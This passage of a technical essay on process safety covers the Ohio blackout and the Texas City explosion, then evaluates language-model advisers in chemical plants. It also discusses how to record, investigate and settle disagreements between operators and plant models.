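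The rule that the grid must survive any single loss gives some protection against such unknowns, because operators can apply it without knowing why a line might fail. The grid met this rule until Harding–Chamberlin tripped. A working contingency analysis with the right line statuses would have shown the violation at once. But Hanna–Juniper tripped 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin, so operators who used the full 30 minutes allowed to restore the margin would have been too late.

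After that, the main remedy left was load shedding, or cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. This was more than a fifth of the area's demand. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and could disconnect few customers remotely. By about 15:46, when the control rooms had begun to realise how serious things were, it may already have been too late. An operator acting much earlier would have had to black out a large part of two cities based on phone calls that the screens seemed to contradict.

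### The Texas City explosion of 23 March 2005

The operators' own customs were part of the hazard at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent government investigator, describes the accident in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

The crew was restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. The level instrument covered only a short span near the bottom, up to about 2.7 metres, and gave its reading as a percentage of that span. Investigators later calculated the real levels.

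| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading (m) | Actual level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 | 43 |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 | 48 |

The reading fell while the tower filled. Once liquid covers an instrument of this type, the reading depends on the liquid's density instead of its depth, and heating the liquid makes it less dense.

The operator at the control board had several reasons to believe the reading. In his experience, the level fell as the tower warmed up and liquid filled the connected equipment. He did not know that the night shift had already filled that equipment, because the log entry was a single vague line. A second high-level alarm was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm the reading. Nobody could check the level by eye, because the sight glass had been unusable for years. Before the start-up, staff had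 reported that the level instrument was inaccurate. Supervisors put off the repair until afterwards, and the people running the start-up did not know the reading was wrong.

The written procedure was to fill the tower to a reading of 50%, then let a controller hold the level there by sending liquid to storage. The night shift filled it to 99%. Operators usually started with extra liquid and ran the drain valve by hand because the level tended to swing during start-up. If the level fell too low, the furnace that heated the tower's contents could shut down or be damaged.

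The CSB examined 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them the level went above the instrument's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The high-level alarm was on for over 50 hours in total, compared with about five for the low-level alarm. The custom of running the level high protected the furnace, but it regularly left operators with no way of knowing how full the tower was.

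None of the earlier start-ups had ended in an explosion, which made the custom look safe. But if every start-up had carried a 15% risk of an explosion, there would still have been a chance of about 5% of getting through 18 in a row:

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05

The earlier start-ups had also produced warnings. In two since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had exceeded the level at which the relief valves open, and nobody had investigated either incident.

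BP's own report named staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Following the procedure would probably have prevented the overflow even with the faulty instrument. The reading was still 78% ten minutes before the tower overflowed, so a controller set to 50% would have kept draining it. But the procedure would have helped only if the operator had felt free to open the valve. He had closed it partly because he thought he had been told not to send that product to storage, while his colleagues thought the instruction was about another product.

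The CSB blamed managers for letting the procedure go out of date. The procedure gave no guidance on the swings in level, or on stopping a start-up and resuming it with another crew, as happened that night. Managers also let staff mark any step as not applicable and proceed differently. The written procedure no longer described the plant well enough to start it up, and the custom that replaced it was more dangerous.

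A very simple plant model would have cast doubt on the level reading:

liquid gained per hour = flow in − flow out

At 10:10 the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day going into the tower and 4,100 coming out. The outflow figure was false because the valve was shut, but even if both figures had been right, the tower would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour while the level reading fell. The inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and neither the display nor the procedure prompted the operator to subtract one from the other. British safety officials had already recommended that displays include balances of inflow and outflow where appropriate, after a 1994 explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven.

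At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating, as in earlier start-ups, and opened a vent. A minute later the operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the drain valve. Hot liquid started to flow out at 12:59, through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The warmer feed helped to heat the liquid in the tower, which expanded, began to boil and overflowed at 13:14. Draining the tower had been the right thing to do all morning, but by then it may have made the overflow happen sooner. The relief valves opened and sent liquid to an old vent stack, which also overflowed, and the vapour exploded at 13:20.

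### Who knew, and how long they had

The table treats the two Ohio control rooms separately because they had different problems.

| | Midwest ISO | FirstEnergy | Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the correct information | PJM knew that Stuart–Atlanta had tripped | AEP knew of one trip, and FirstEnergy's own computers had data on the others | Nobody knew the level, but some staff had reported the faulty instrument |
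| Why it did not prevail | The model had no automatic link to the line, and an operator was sure it was in service | Operators took the lack of alarms as evidence against the callers | Supervisors postponed the repair, and the false reading matched the operator's experience |
| Time to act | About an hour before FirstEnergy lost its first major line | About 40 minutes from that loss until load shedding may have been too late | Nearly three and a half hours from the restart to the overflow |

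Better listening would have helped the operators in Ohio, because outsiders kept phoning them with information that was mostly right. It would have helped less at Texas City, where everyone in the start-up crew shared the same mistaken belief. The most useful evidence there was a pair of flow readings that nobody compared, and a calculation could have exposed the mistake. In Ohio, the calculation was unreliable until someone phoned PJM and corrected a line status.

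In both accidents, people checked doubtful information against alarms that could not confirm or refute it. FirstEnergy's operators compared AEP's report with alarms that had stopped working, and the Texas City operator compared the level reading with another alarm that did not work. Someone at the Star substation could have determined whether AEP's report was correct by looking at the breakers. FirstEnergy sent staff there at 15:48, 76 minutes after AEP's first call.

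A recommender would have had the same problems. If it had taken its line statuses from the Midwest ISO's model, it would have had no sound basis for advice for much of the afternoon. If engineers had trained it on records of the Texas City start-ups, in which overfilling the tower was normal and had never caused an explosion, it might have recommended the same practice. The operators already believed in that practice and would have had little reason to object.

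Caution would also have been more disruptive in Ohio than at Texas City. In Ohio, the only action still likely to work by mid-afternoon was to cut off a fifth of the area's demand, and an operator would want strong evidence before doing that. At Texas City, the crew could have stopped the feed while someone worked out how much liquid had gone in. If the level reading had turned out to be right, the refinery would have lost an hour.

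## Advisers built on language models and the plant description they are given

Much of the information that could have limited the Ohio blackout reached the control rooms by phone, and an ordinary plant model has no input for a phone call. A language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, can take in such information as sentences. Its training covers pumps, columns and chemistry in general but almost nothing about a particular plant, so someone has to describe the plant to it. That description then serves as the plant model, and it can differ from the plant in the same ways.

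### How a plant gets into the adviser

| Route | Typical contents | Operators' knowledge that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Equipment, control loops, limits, alarm settings | Lasting facts, such as a flow rate at which the pipework shakes |
| Summary of live measurements | Readings, trends, alarms, distance from each limit | Useful habits of calculation, such as subtracting outflow from inflow |
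| Retrieved procedures and logs | Operating procedures, shift logs, maintenance records | Unfinished work and past incidents, if someone wrote them down |
| Simulator | Equations that predict the result of an action | The condition of equipment, if someone changes the right number |
| Conversation | Whatever the operator types | Private information, such as a new smell or noise |

The crude-unit operator could type that an exchanger is fouling, without anyone refitting a model first. The adviser could check her belief against the maintenance records if it had access to them. Operators have no way to pass on to the adviser a skill such as recognising a worn bearing by ear.

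A written description can be too long to give the language model in full, so software often selects the relevant parts. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes an adviser for a simulated acetone plant that stores its description as a network of 680 items and 1,157 links. For each decision, the software starts from the three likeliest faults, the active alarms and the most unusual readings, and fetches whatever is one link away. A note about a scaffold beside a boiler would reach the language model only if someone had linked it to the boiler and the search had started there.

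Live readings also need preparation. On the experimental rig in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), software turned raw sensor values into sentences for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates. A thermometer that reads 3 °C low would be harder to catch because its readings would look normal.

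Logs may help less than hoped. At the settling tank in Nanjing, using a language model to read shift logs and maintenance records barely improved the estimates.

Some advisers can also run simulations. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (Liang, Groll and Sin, 2026) describes a language model connected to a commercial process simulator so that people can operate the simulator with plain-language instructions. This makes the simulator easier to use but does not improve its accuracy.

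### The Tennessee Eastman study

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. Language models handled abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993, and no human approved their decisions. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. It shuts down automatically if the reactor gets too hot, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or a vessel's level leaves its permitted range.

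The basic controls were ordinary control loops from a published design, without the component that corrects the mix of reactants or the one that cuts production as the plant approaches a limit. An engineered reference controller had both components switched on. The language model started with the basic controls and could switch on either component, change nine setpoints within fixed ranges, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly. The software consulted the model when a new alarm went off and every two hours, up to 12 times in a simulated 48-hour run.

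Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three different sets of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. The basic controls alone could handle five of the scenarios. In another five the plant always tripped under those controls, and in the remaining three they could not follow a requested change in the product's composition.

| Controller | Episodes within limits, out of 39 | Cost of language model per episode |
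|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | 24 | none |
| Reference controller | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |

A fixed rule table also matched the best language models. Its rules cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the two components when alarms persisted, and adjusted a setpoint when a level alarm went off. Alhazmi acknowledges that switching on the two components is enough to resolve the five dangerous scenarios. A plant that already has such components may not need a language model to switch them on.

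Alhazmi argues that the language model's real contribution was diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table. But the rules responded to alarm thresholds rather than inferring causes, which makes them a weak baseline for diagnosis. Four of the five dangerous scenarios also involved the same reactant imbalance, so an adviser that always named feed composition as the cause would probably have been right in 12 of the 15 episodes.

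The scoring was generous too. An episode counted as correct if the model named a right cause at any of its consultations, choosing from a list of twelve labels. Some scenarios had two acceptable labels. Someone who picked four different labels at random would hit at least one of two right ones with probability

1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 58%

The score of 15 out of 15 is well above that, so the model was not guessing. But its final diagnosis was right less often than this score suggests, and an operator deciding what to inspect needs to know which of several diagnoses to believe.

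In one case, the outcome seems to have depended on the diagnosis. With reactants out of balance at high production, Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, it identified the imbalance, switched on the reactant correction and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running. This is a single pair of runs, and a language model can answer differently when asked again, so chance could also explain the difference.

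Across the four configurations, the language models also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of these interventions caused a trip. In the dangerous episodes, Sonnet-5 at high effort ran the reactant feed about 19% below the reference controller's rate. The main measure of success was staying within limits, so this lost production does not lower the model's results in the table. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators, who might also have cut the feed.

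### A subtraction missing from the summary

Before each consultation, software condensed the last four hours of measurements into a summary. For every hard limit, it calculated how far the plant was from the limit and how soon it would reach it. For operating targets, such as the product's composition, it listed the setpoint and the measurement but not the difference between them.

In one scenario, the target for the product's composition changed from 54% to 40%. Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the composition settled 13.6 percentage points from its target, almost exactly where it had started. Alhazmi then added one line to the summary:

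deviation = measured value − setpoint

With this line, the model switched on the reactant correction in all three runs, and the composition settled within 0.2 points of the target. In the other six runs with a change of composition, the model had acted without the line.

At Texas City, the inflow and outflow were also both available, but nobody compared them. If an experienced operator habitually makes a particular comparison, a line of code can add it to the summary given to the adviser, and this may be among the most useful things the operator could contribute. But the summary cannot show what no instrument measures, such as the fouling in the crude unit.

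Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which their adviser had failed and gave it extra material, such as an operating manual and further descriptions of how the process behaves, but the results did not consistently improve. In several trials, the language models kept proposing more reflux, the liquid pumped back into the column, while the drum that supplied it was draining, even though they had the relevant information about the drum. The models were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, small models from 2025, so stronger ones might do better.

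### When the proposer and the checker share a simulator

Alhazmi's adviser could try an action on a simulator before proposing it. A separate program then simulated the plant's next six hours under the proposed action and vetoed the action if it was likely to trip the plant or use up too much of a safety margin. Both steps used the same nominal simulator, which leaves out the disturbance upsetting the plant.

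The heater from the earlier example shows how an error can pass both steps. An adviser that uses the heater's inaccurate model will propose a firing rate of 52.9, where the real temperature is about 406 °C. A checker that uses the same model will calculate 400 °C, which is just within the limit, and approve the proposal. A cruder check that drew a straight line through the measured temperatures at firing rates of 30 and 40 would predict about 406 °C and reject it.

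When two checks each miss 10% of dangerous proposals, only 1% get past both if their errors are independent, but 10% still do if both checks miss the same ones.

The veto rejected no proposals in Alhazmi's main series of 39 episodes. Simpler checks on range and timing rejected three, all at or just beyond a fixed limit. Alhazmi then removed the veto, and later all the checks, and the plant stayed within limits in every episode under both conditions. This is good evidence that the adviser did not need the checks to keep the plant within limits. But the adviser could still consult the simulator in those runs, so it may have discarded the actions that the veto would have caught. The tests do not show whether the veto would catch an action that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe.

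The nominal model also supplied the summary's forecasts and a table of how the plant responds to each input. But the summary compared the plant's recent behaviour with the nominal model and noted whether earlier actions had worked as predicted, so an attentive adviser could find signs that the simulator was wrong. GLM-5.2 had this information in both episodes it lost. In each, the simulator predicted that an action would be safe, but the action later contributed to a trip.

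*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with the same overlap. A digital twin, a simulation linked to a particular plant, supplies the language model's engineering knowledge and also tests the actions the model proposes. An error in the twin could lead to a faulty proposal and then go unnoticed in the test.

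### Equipment faults that the simulator does not know about

Alhazmi's study did not test unmodelled equipment faults in any depth. It used only disturbances built into the benchmark and added no sensor or actuator faults. The five dangerous scenarios all began with a change in the reactants' composition or the loss of a feed. Engineers had already prepared every remedy the scenarios required. Alhazmi writes that an operator's familiarity with the plant is most valuable when the plant departs from the nominal model, but the study provides little evidence of how the adviser would perform in those conditions.

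Vyas and Mercangöz simulated broken equipment, including failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leaking drum and a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The plant stopped in 18 of their 20 scenarios when no adviser intervened. With checks in place, three of the four language models reduced the number of stoppages to between five and eight. In four scenarios with a failing condenser, no single permitted action would have kept the plant within limits.

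One of their checks simulated each proposal on an exact copy of the plant, complete with the current fault. The value of this is clearest with the leaking drum. Its contents M change according to

dM/dt = C − (R + D + L)

where C is the condensed liquid coming in, R is the reflux, D is the product drawn off and L is the leak. In an early series of runs without checks, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, so the controls drew off more liquid. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, instead of at 46 minutes with no adviser. With the simulation check, the software chose to cut production and reduce the reflux, which kept the plant running until the scheduled end of the leak.

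In practice, a simulator would include the leak only if someone had found it. The leak was 100 kilomoles an hour, or about 1.7 a minute, and the drum's low and high trips are about 35 kilomoles apart. A simulator with the leak rate L set to zero would overestimate the drum's contents by that range within 21 minutes if nothing else changed. It might then approve the action that emptied the drum. Vyas and Mercangöz say they did not test this kind of mismatch but plan to.

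Having the same language model review its own proposals was also tested. It led to two more stops in two of the five series of runs and made little or no difference in the others. Each scenario was run only once, so these changes could be due to chance. A model that reviews its own proposal may well repeat its original mistake.

Fixed rules checked whether a proposal had the required authority, evidence and procedure, without simulating it. With these rules, the number of stops fell from 13 to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest language model, but rose from 7 to 8 for Qwen3 8B. The rules accepted only measurements, equipment states and facts from the stored description as evidence. A field operator who smelled a leak would have nowhere to enter it, so a system built this way needs a place for human observations, with the time and the observer's name.

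In all these runs, the simulation was paused while the adviser worked. Another model, Mistral 7B, took an average of 405 seconds (nearly seven minutes) to reach a decision with the simulation check. When the reflux pump failed and nobody acted, the plant stopped after about seven minutes, so a correct answer at that speed would probably have come too late.

### Honeywell's assistant in working plants

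Honeywell, which makes plant control systems, launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 after pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The assistant combines site knowledge with language models that analyse plant data as it arrives and warn operators of coming problems. Honeywell claims that predictions in the pilots came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have gone off.

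In an earlier announcement, Honeywell (2025) reported that preliminary results from a pilot on the delayed coking unit at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas included five successful forecasts, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The refinery's general manager said only that the product "could contribute" to safer operations and less downtime.

None of the announcements reports how many warnings were false or how many alarms came without one. Five correct forecasts would be useful alongside two false ones, but operators would soon ignore the system if there were 500. A simple extrapolation can also give several minutes' notice. If a reading x is rising at a rate s towards an alarm limit L, the time left is

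τ = (L − x)/s

If a temperature is 8 °C below its limit and rising by 1 °C a minute, simple division gives eight minutes' warning without a language model. To show what the assistant adds, Honeywell would have to compare it with a calculation like this on the same data.

Successful warnings are as hard to verify as successful overrides, because an operator who acts on a forecast may prevent the predicted alarm. Engineers could measure the assistant's accuracy by recording its forecasts for a few months without showing them to operators, while the normal alarms stayed on.

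The evidence from working plants still seems to come from the vendor. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeats the 5-to-10-minute figure without independent data, and no one appears to have published an independent field trial.

In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that includes the assistant and can also act on the operator's behalf. It demonstrated the platform at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi and again quoted 5 to 10 minutes. False forecasts matter more with this product because they can lead it to change the plant needlessly, not just distract the operator with a warning.

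### Chat windows and dashboards

A chat-based adviser changes how people look for evidence, even when the data stay the same. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts. Both drew on the same year of synthetic factory data. Each manager did three tasks of increasing difficulty, and the table shows their average share of the available points.

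| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot's advantage in accuracy shrank significantly between the easy task and the hard one. Its slight deficit on the hard task and its small lead overall could both be due to chance. People found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but this benefit also shrank as the tasks got harder. They finished the easier tasks faster with it, but not the three tasks as a whole. They were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone.

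Figliè and colleagues had expected the chatbot's advantage to fade. A dashboard shows several readings at once, while a chatbot gives answers one at a time, and users must remember them and trust figures whose source they cannot see. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the trend.

The participants were managers working online with no alarms to handle, and only 16 of them came from oil and gas, utilities or mining, so the results may not carry over to a control room. Still, an operator who doubts a recommendation has to compare several readings over time, which is more like the hard task than the easy one. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces. For the crude unit, that could mean showing the adviser's answer next to the temperature trends it used, so that the operator could see that the whole row of exchangers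 had only one thermometer.

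## Recording and settling disagreements between model and operator

Engineers can do much to settle a disagreement before it happens. If they had asked the crude-unit operators about fouling and recorded that the plant model assumes clean exchangers, the operator who refused 25,000 barrels a day could have pointed to the assumption she doubted.

### Before start-up

Boder recommends that the engineer ask shift operators at the design stage how they run the unit by hand and which limits they watch. If one shift holds back the feed whenever a certain crude arrives and another does not, the difference reflects either private information or a habit, and the engineer can find out which before the controller is in use. Boder also wants operators to feel that they share ownership of the design. His advice comes from long practice, and he does not compare controllers designed this way with others.

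Operators may leave out the most useful things when asked how they work. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which factory operators who wrote training material together kept to the standard procedures and omitted their informal knowledge. At one factory Kernan Freire and colleagues studied, an operator restarted a stopped filling machine by pouring water over a canister, a trick that was not in the manuals.

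The critical decision method tries to reach this kind of knowledge by asking about one real event. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in 1989, after work with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for a difficult case in which the person's own decision mattered, and they go over it several times:

1. The operator tells the story with few interruptions.
2. The two of them draw up a timeline and mark the points where the operator could have acted differently.
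3. At each point, the interviewer asks what the operator noticed, what they expected to happen, and what else they considered.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. Would a new operator have noticed the same thing? What if the crude had been lighter?

An interview about a bad week last March might reveal that one heavy blend of crude fouls the third exchanger in the row after about six weeks. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this kind of interview in 1993 with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who described early signs of infection that the medical literature did not list. Their study is good evidence that the interviews can bring out unrecorded knowledge, although it was not done in a process plant. People also misremember, so engineers should compare each claim with the plant's history before building it into a model.

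American law already requires some of this groundwork. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The team that analyses the hazards must include at least one employee with experience of the process. The resulting documents provide a first draft of the constraint list, but they may omit limits that affect only profit or wear, which the engineers have to get from the operators.

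The engineers can then list what the plant model takes for granted. The entries below are invented.

| Assumption | Last checked | Sign that it has failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every exchanger transfers heat as it did when clean | April | The temperature at the end of the row falls, perhaps late | The furnace reaches its limit sooner than predicted |
| The feed is one of four listed blends | At each tank change | The laboratory finds an unusual density | Several predictions go wrong together |
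| The thermometer at the end of the row is accurate to 1 °C | June | A second thermometer disagrees | The advice contains the same error |
| The furnace is the only limit on feed above 24,000 barrels a day | June, in interviews with three shifts | Operators hold back the feed for another reason | The unit may cross a limit that the model lacks |

The validity range would go below the table, for example feed rates from 20,000 to 24,500 barrels a day. The recommender could then flag a rate of 25,000 as outside the range. Such lists are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make disputes shorter or rarer.

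### The override record

Suppose the recommender advises 25,000 barrels at ten past two on a Tuesday morning. The operator holds the feed at 24,000 and makes this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Tuesday 02:10. Raise feed from 24,000 to 25,000 barrels a day. Model version 14. |
| Action | Feed capped at 24,000. Rest of the controller left on. |
| Reason | Exchanger 3 may be fouling, and the others may not make up the lost heat at a higher rate. |
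| Evidence | This blend fouled exchanger 3 in March after about six weeks. It has now run for seven. Not checked: whether maintenance has cleaned it since. |
| Conditions | Heavy blend. End of row at 250 °C. Furnace at 95% of its limit. |
| Outcome | Blank until someone has checked the exchanger. |
| Expiry date | Friday 06:00, or as soon as someone measures exchanger 3. |

Software can fill in the recommendation, the action and the conditions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems. It also recommends identifying the AI in the log separately from users and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether a person or the recommender changed a setpoint.

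The evidence field separates what the operator knows from what she infers, and lists what she hasn't checked. The outcome should not be "ran steadily at 24,000", because the unit would have done that whether or not she was right.

The expiry date keeps the cap from staying in place after everyone has forgotten it. When the date passes, the software should prompt the shift to renew or lift the cap. It should not raise the feed automatically, because that would be dangerous if nobody had checked the exchanger.

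Kernan Freire and colleagues worked out a similar form with two operators and two managers. It covered the symptoms of a problem, the machine component, the type of issue, the location, the current task, the solution and the root cause. The form was for sharing solutions to production problems, so it had no field for a software recommendation or an expiry date. The study is useful evidence on whether operators will fill in such forms, but whether override records lead to better decisions is untested.

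### Asking for an adjustment

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it does not use. The algorithm then takes the answer as an input. This way, even people whose own forecasts are worse than the algorithm's can improve its forecasts. In a plant, an engineer could ask the operator how much to adjust the software's feed rate, rather than what feed rate she thinks is right. To answer the second question, she would have to repeat the whole calculation in her head, including the parts that the software does better.

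The question helps because people are inconsistent. An operator who sees the same readings on two different nights may suggest two different feed rates. In a simplified version, let b be the change that her private information really justifies. Let e₁ be her random error in using the readings that the software also has, and e₂ her random error in judging the private information. If the software handles its own readings correctly, then

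her direct answer − the software's answer = b + e₁ + e₂

her adjustment = b + e₂

The second question leaves out e₁. Suppose b varies from night to night with a standard deviation of s, the noise in the answer has variance v, and everything follows a normal distribution. If the software has learned from past answers how much weight to give her, the variance of the remaining error is

s²v/(s² + v)

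With s at 1,000 barrels a day, e₁ typically 1,000 and e₂ typically 500, the typical errors are:

| What the software uses | Typical error (barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| Its own readings only | 1,000 |
| Its readings and her direct answer | 745 |
| Its readings and her adjustment | 447 |

If she judges the private information poorly, with e₂ typically 2,000, the last two figures become 913 and 894, so the engineer's choice of question hardly matters.

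Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved the same pattern for their own models. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error in using the shared data and shrinks with their random error in using private information. It disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent. Controlled experiments with students and paid online workers supported these predictions, but the experiments used forecasting tasks, and process operators may be more or less consistent than students.

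The operator would answer −1,000 if she believes the exchanger is fouled and zero if she learns that someone has cleaned it. On most nights her answer should be zero. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a habit of giving the algorithm the same weight every time. A question that makes zero an ordinary answer may discourage that habit.

Blending the operator's figure with the software's makes sense when an error in either direction would do about as much harm. If too much feed could damage the furnace, the engineer should treat the operator's figure as a temporary cap and find out whether it is right.

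### Finding the cause

A disagreement may be about how the plant will behave or about what the goal should be. Comparing the operator's prediction for 25,000 barrels with the model's can show which. If she predicts that the furnace will reach its limit and the model predicts that it won't, a measurement can settle the matter. If both predict the same temperatures and she still objects, perhaps because hard firing shortens the life of the furnace tubes, the disagreement is about the goal, and more temperature measurements will not resolve it.

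| Cause | Deciding evidence | Safe action meanwhile | Change that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Sound instruments or an inspection contradict the model, or a bounded plant test does | Cap the affected variable and leave the rest of the controller on | Refit the model, add an input or constraint, or narrow the validity range |
| Faulty instrument | A second instrument or a laboratory sample contradicts the first | Stop the controller using the reading and keep a wider margin | Repair the instrument and exclude its bad data from any refit |
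| Mistaken operator | An inspection or maintenance record contradicts the belief | Keep the more cautious setting until someone has checked | Lift the cap and tell every shift what the check found |
| Disputed objective | Both sides predict the same result but value it differently | Keep to the approved targets and limits | Whoever is responsible for the target changes it or confirms it in writing |

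A disagreement can have several causes at once. Which setting is cautious depends on the plant. Less feed is usually safer for a furnace, but at Texas City the operators thought a high level was cautious because it protected the furnace.

In the crude-unit dispute, the maintenance record is the easiest thing to check. A colleague remembers that a crew cleaned "the exchanger" last month. The US rule requires inspection records for pressure vessels and piping to identify the equipment, for example by serial number, and to give the date, the inspector's name and the result. If the crew inspected the exchanger while it was open, and the recorded serial number belongs to exchanger 2, the operator's information is not out of date, although this does not prove that exchanger 3 is fouled.

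Technicians next attach temporary thermometers to the pipes on either side of exchanger 3. At this feed rate, the exchanger warmed the crude by 30 °C when clean and now warms it by 18 °C. Each thermometer is accurate to 1 °C, so the measured rise could be wrong by 2 °C at most. The technicians also confirm that the hot stream has its usual flow and temperature, because a cooler stream would have the same effect as fouling. They then check the thermometer at the end of the row and find that it is accurate.

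The operator was right about the fouling, but the other exchangers might still cope at 25,000 barrels. A bounded plant test can answer that. The furnace has to heat the crude to 360 °C, and in this example its load, as a percentage of its limit, is

load = F(360 − T)/27,900

where F is the feed in barrels a day and T is the temperature in degrees at the end of the row. The plant model predicted a T of 249 °C at 25,000 barrels, which gives a load of 99.5%. The engineers and the shift agree to raise the feed by 200 barrels at a time, wait for the unit to settle, and stop if the trend suggests that the next step would exceed 100%.

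| Feed (barrels a day) | End of row (°C) | Furnace load |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 250 | 94.6% |
| 24,200 | 249 | 96.3% |
| 24,400 | 248 | 97.9% |
| 24,600 | 247 | 99.6% |

Each step added about 1.7 percentage points to the furnace load. The next would have taken it to about 101.3%, so they stopped. At 25,000 barrels the load would have been about 103%. The operator was right to refuse, but her cap kept the unit from processing another 600 barrels a day. If the thermometers had shown a rise of 30 °C, she would have been wrong, and the engineers could have lifted the cap the same day.

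This test is reasonable because the engineers can measure the furnace load, reverse each step and stop before the limit. If a small overshoot could hurt someone, they should rely on inspection or keep the cap until the next shutdown.

CISA also suggests training staff to validate AI outputs independently with alternative sensors, such as human senses or vibration, temperature and voltage readings. Inspections, second measurements and step tests are established engineering practice, but nobody appears to have tested them as a complete procedure for settling disputes with a recommender. Modifier adaptation automates part of the work, but only for quantities that the plant measures.

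Someone also has to read the records in time. Forbes and colleagues suggest that operations staff monitor a controller every day or week, engineers every month or quarter, and managers every three to six months. They report that responsibility for monitoring is often vague. A cap that expires on Friday would lapse long before a monthly engineering review, so each override needs a named person to follow it up within days.

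### Management of change

Management of change is the formal review that a hazardous plant must carry out before it alters equipment, procedures or limits. The US rule covers, among other things, most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place, so it would normally cover a crude unit. It exempts a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. For other changes, the employer's written procedures must address:

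- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- who has to authorise it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed part of the process starts up, and update the safety information and procedures if the change affects them.

These requirements don't mention plant models, but the non-mandatory guidance attached to the rule counts computer program revisions as equipment changes, along with changes in alarms and interlocks. It lists changes in production rates, new raw materials and experimentation as possible changes in technology. It also states that operators need flexibility within the established limits.

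Holding the crude unit at 24,000 barrels falls within that flexibility if the written limits allow it. The step test would need a review if it went above the documented maximum feed, and a cautious site would review it anyway as an experiment. Changing the exchanger's heat transfer in the plant model is a program revision. Under the guidance, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. A permanent thermometer between the exchangers would be new equipment, and someone would have to add it to the drawings.

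Frequent retraining fits the rule less well, because a network that engineers retrain every week would produce 52 program revisions a year. A plant might review the retraining method once and limit how much the predictions may change without another review, but the rule does not state whether that would be enough.

The guidance strongly supports expiry dates. It recommends a time limit for each temporary change, noting that such changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if uncontrolled. The review should also ensure that equipment and procedures return to their original condition afterwards.

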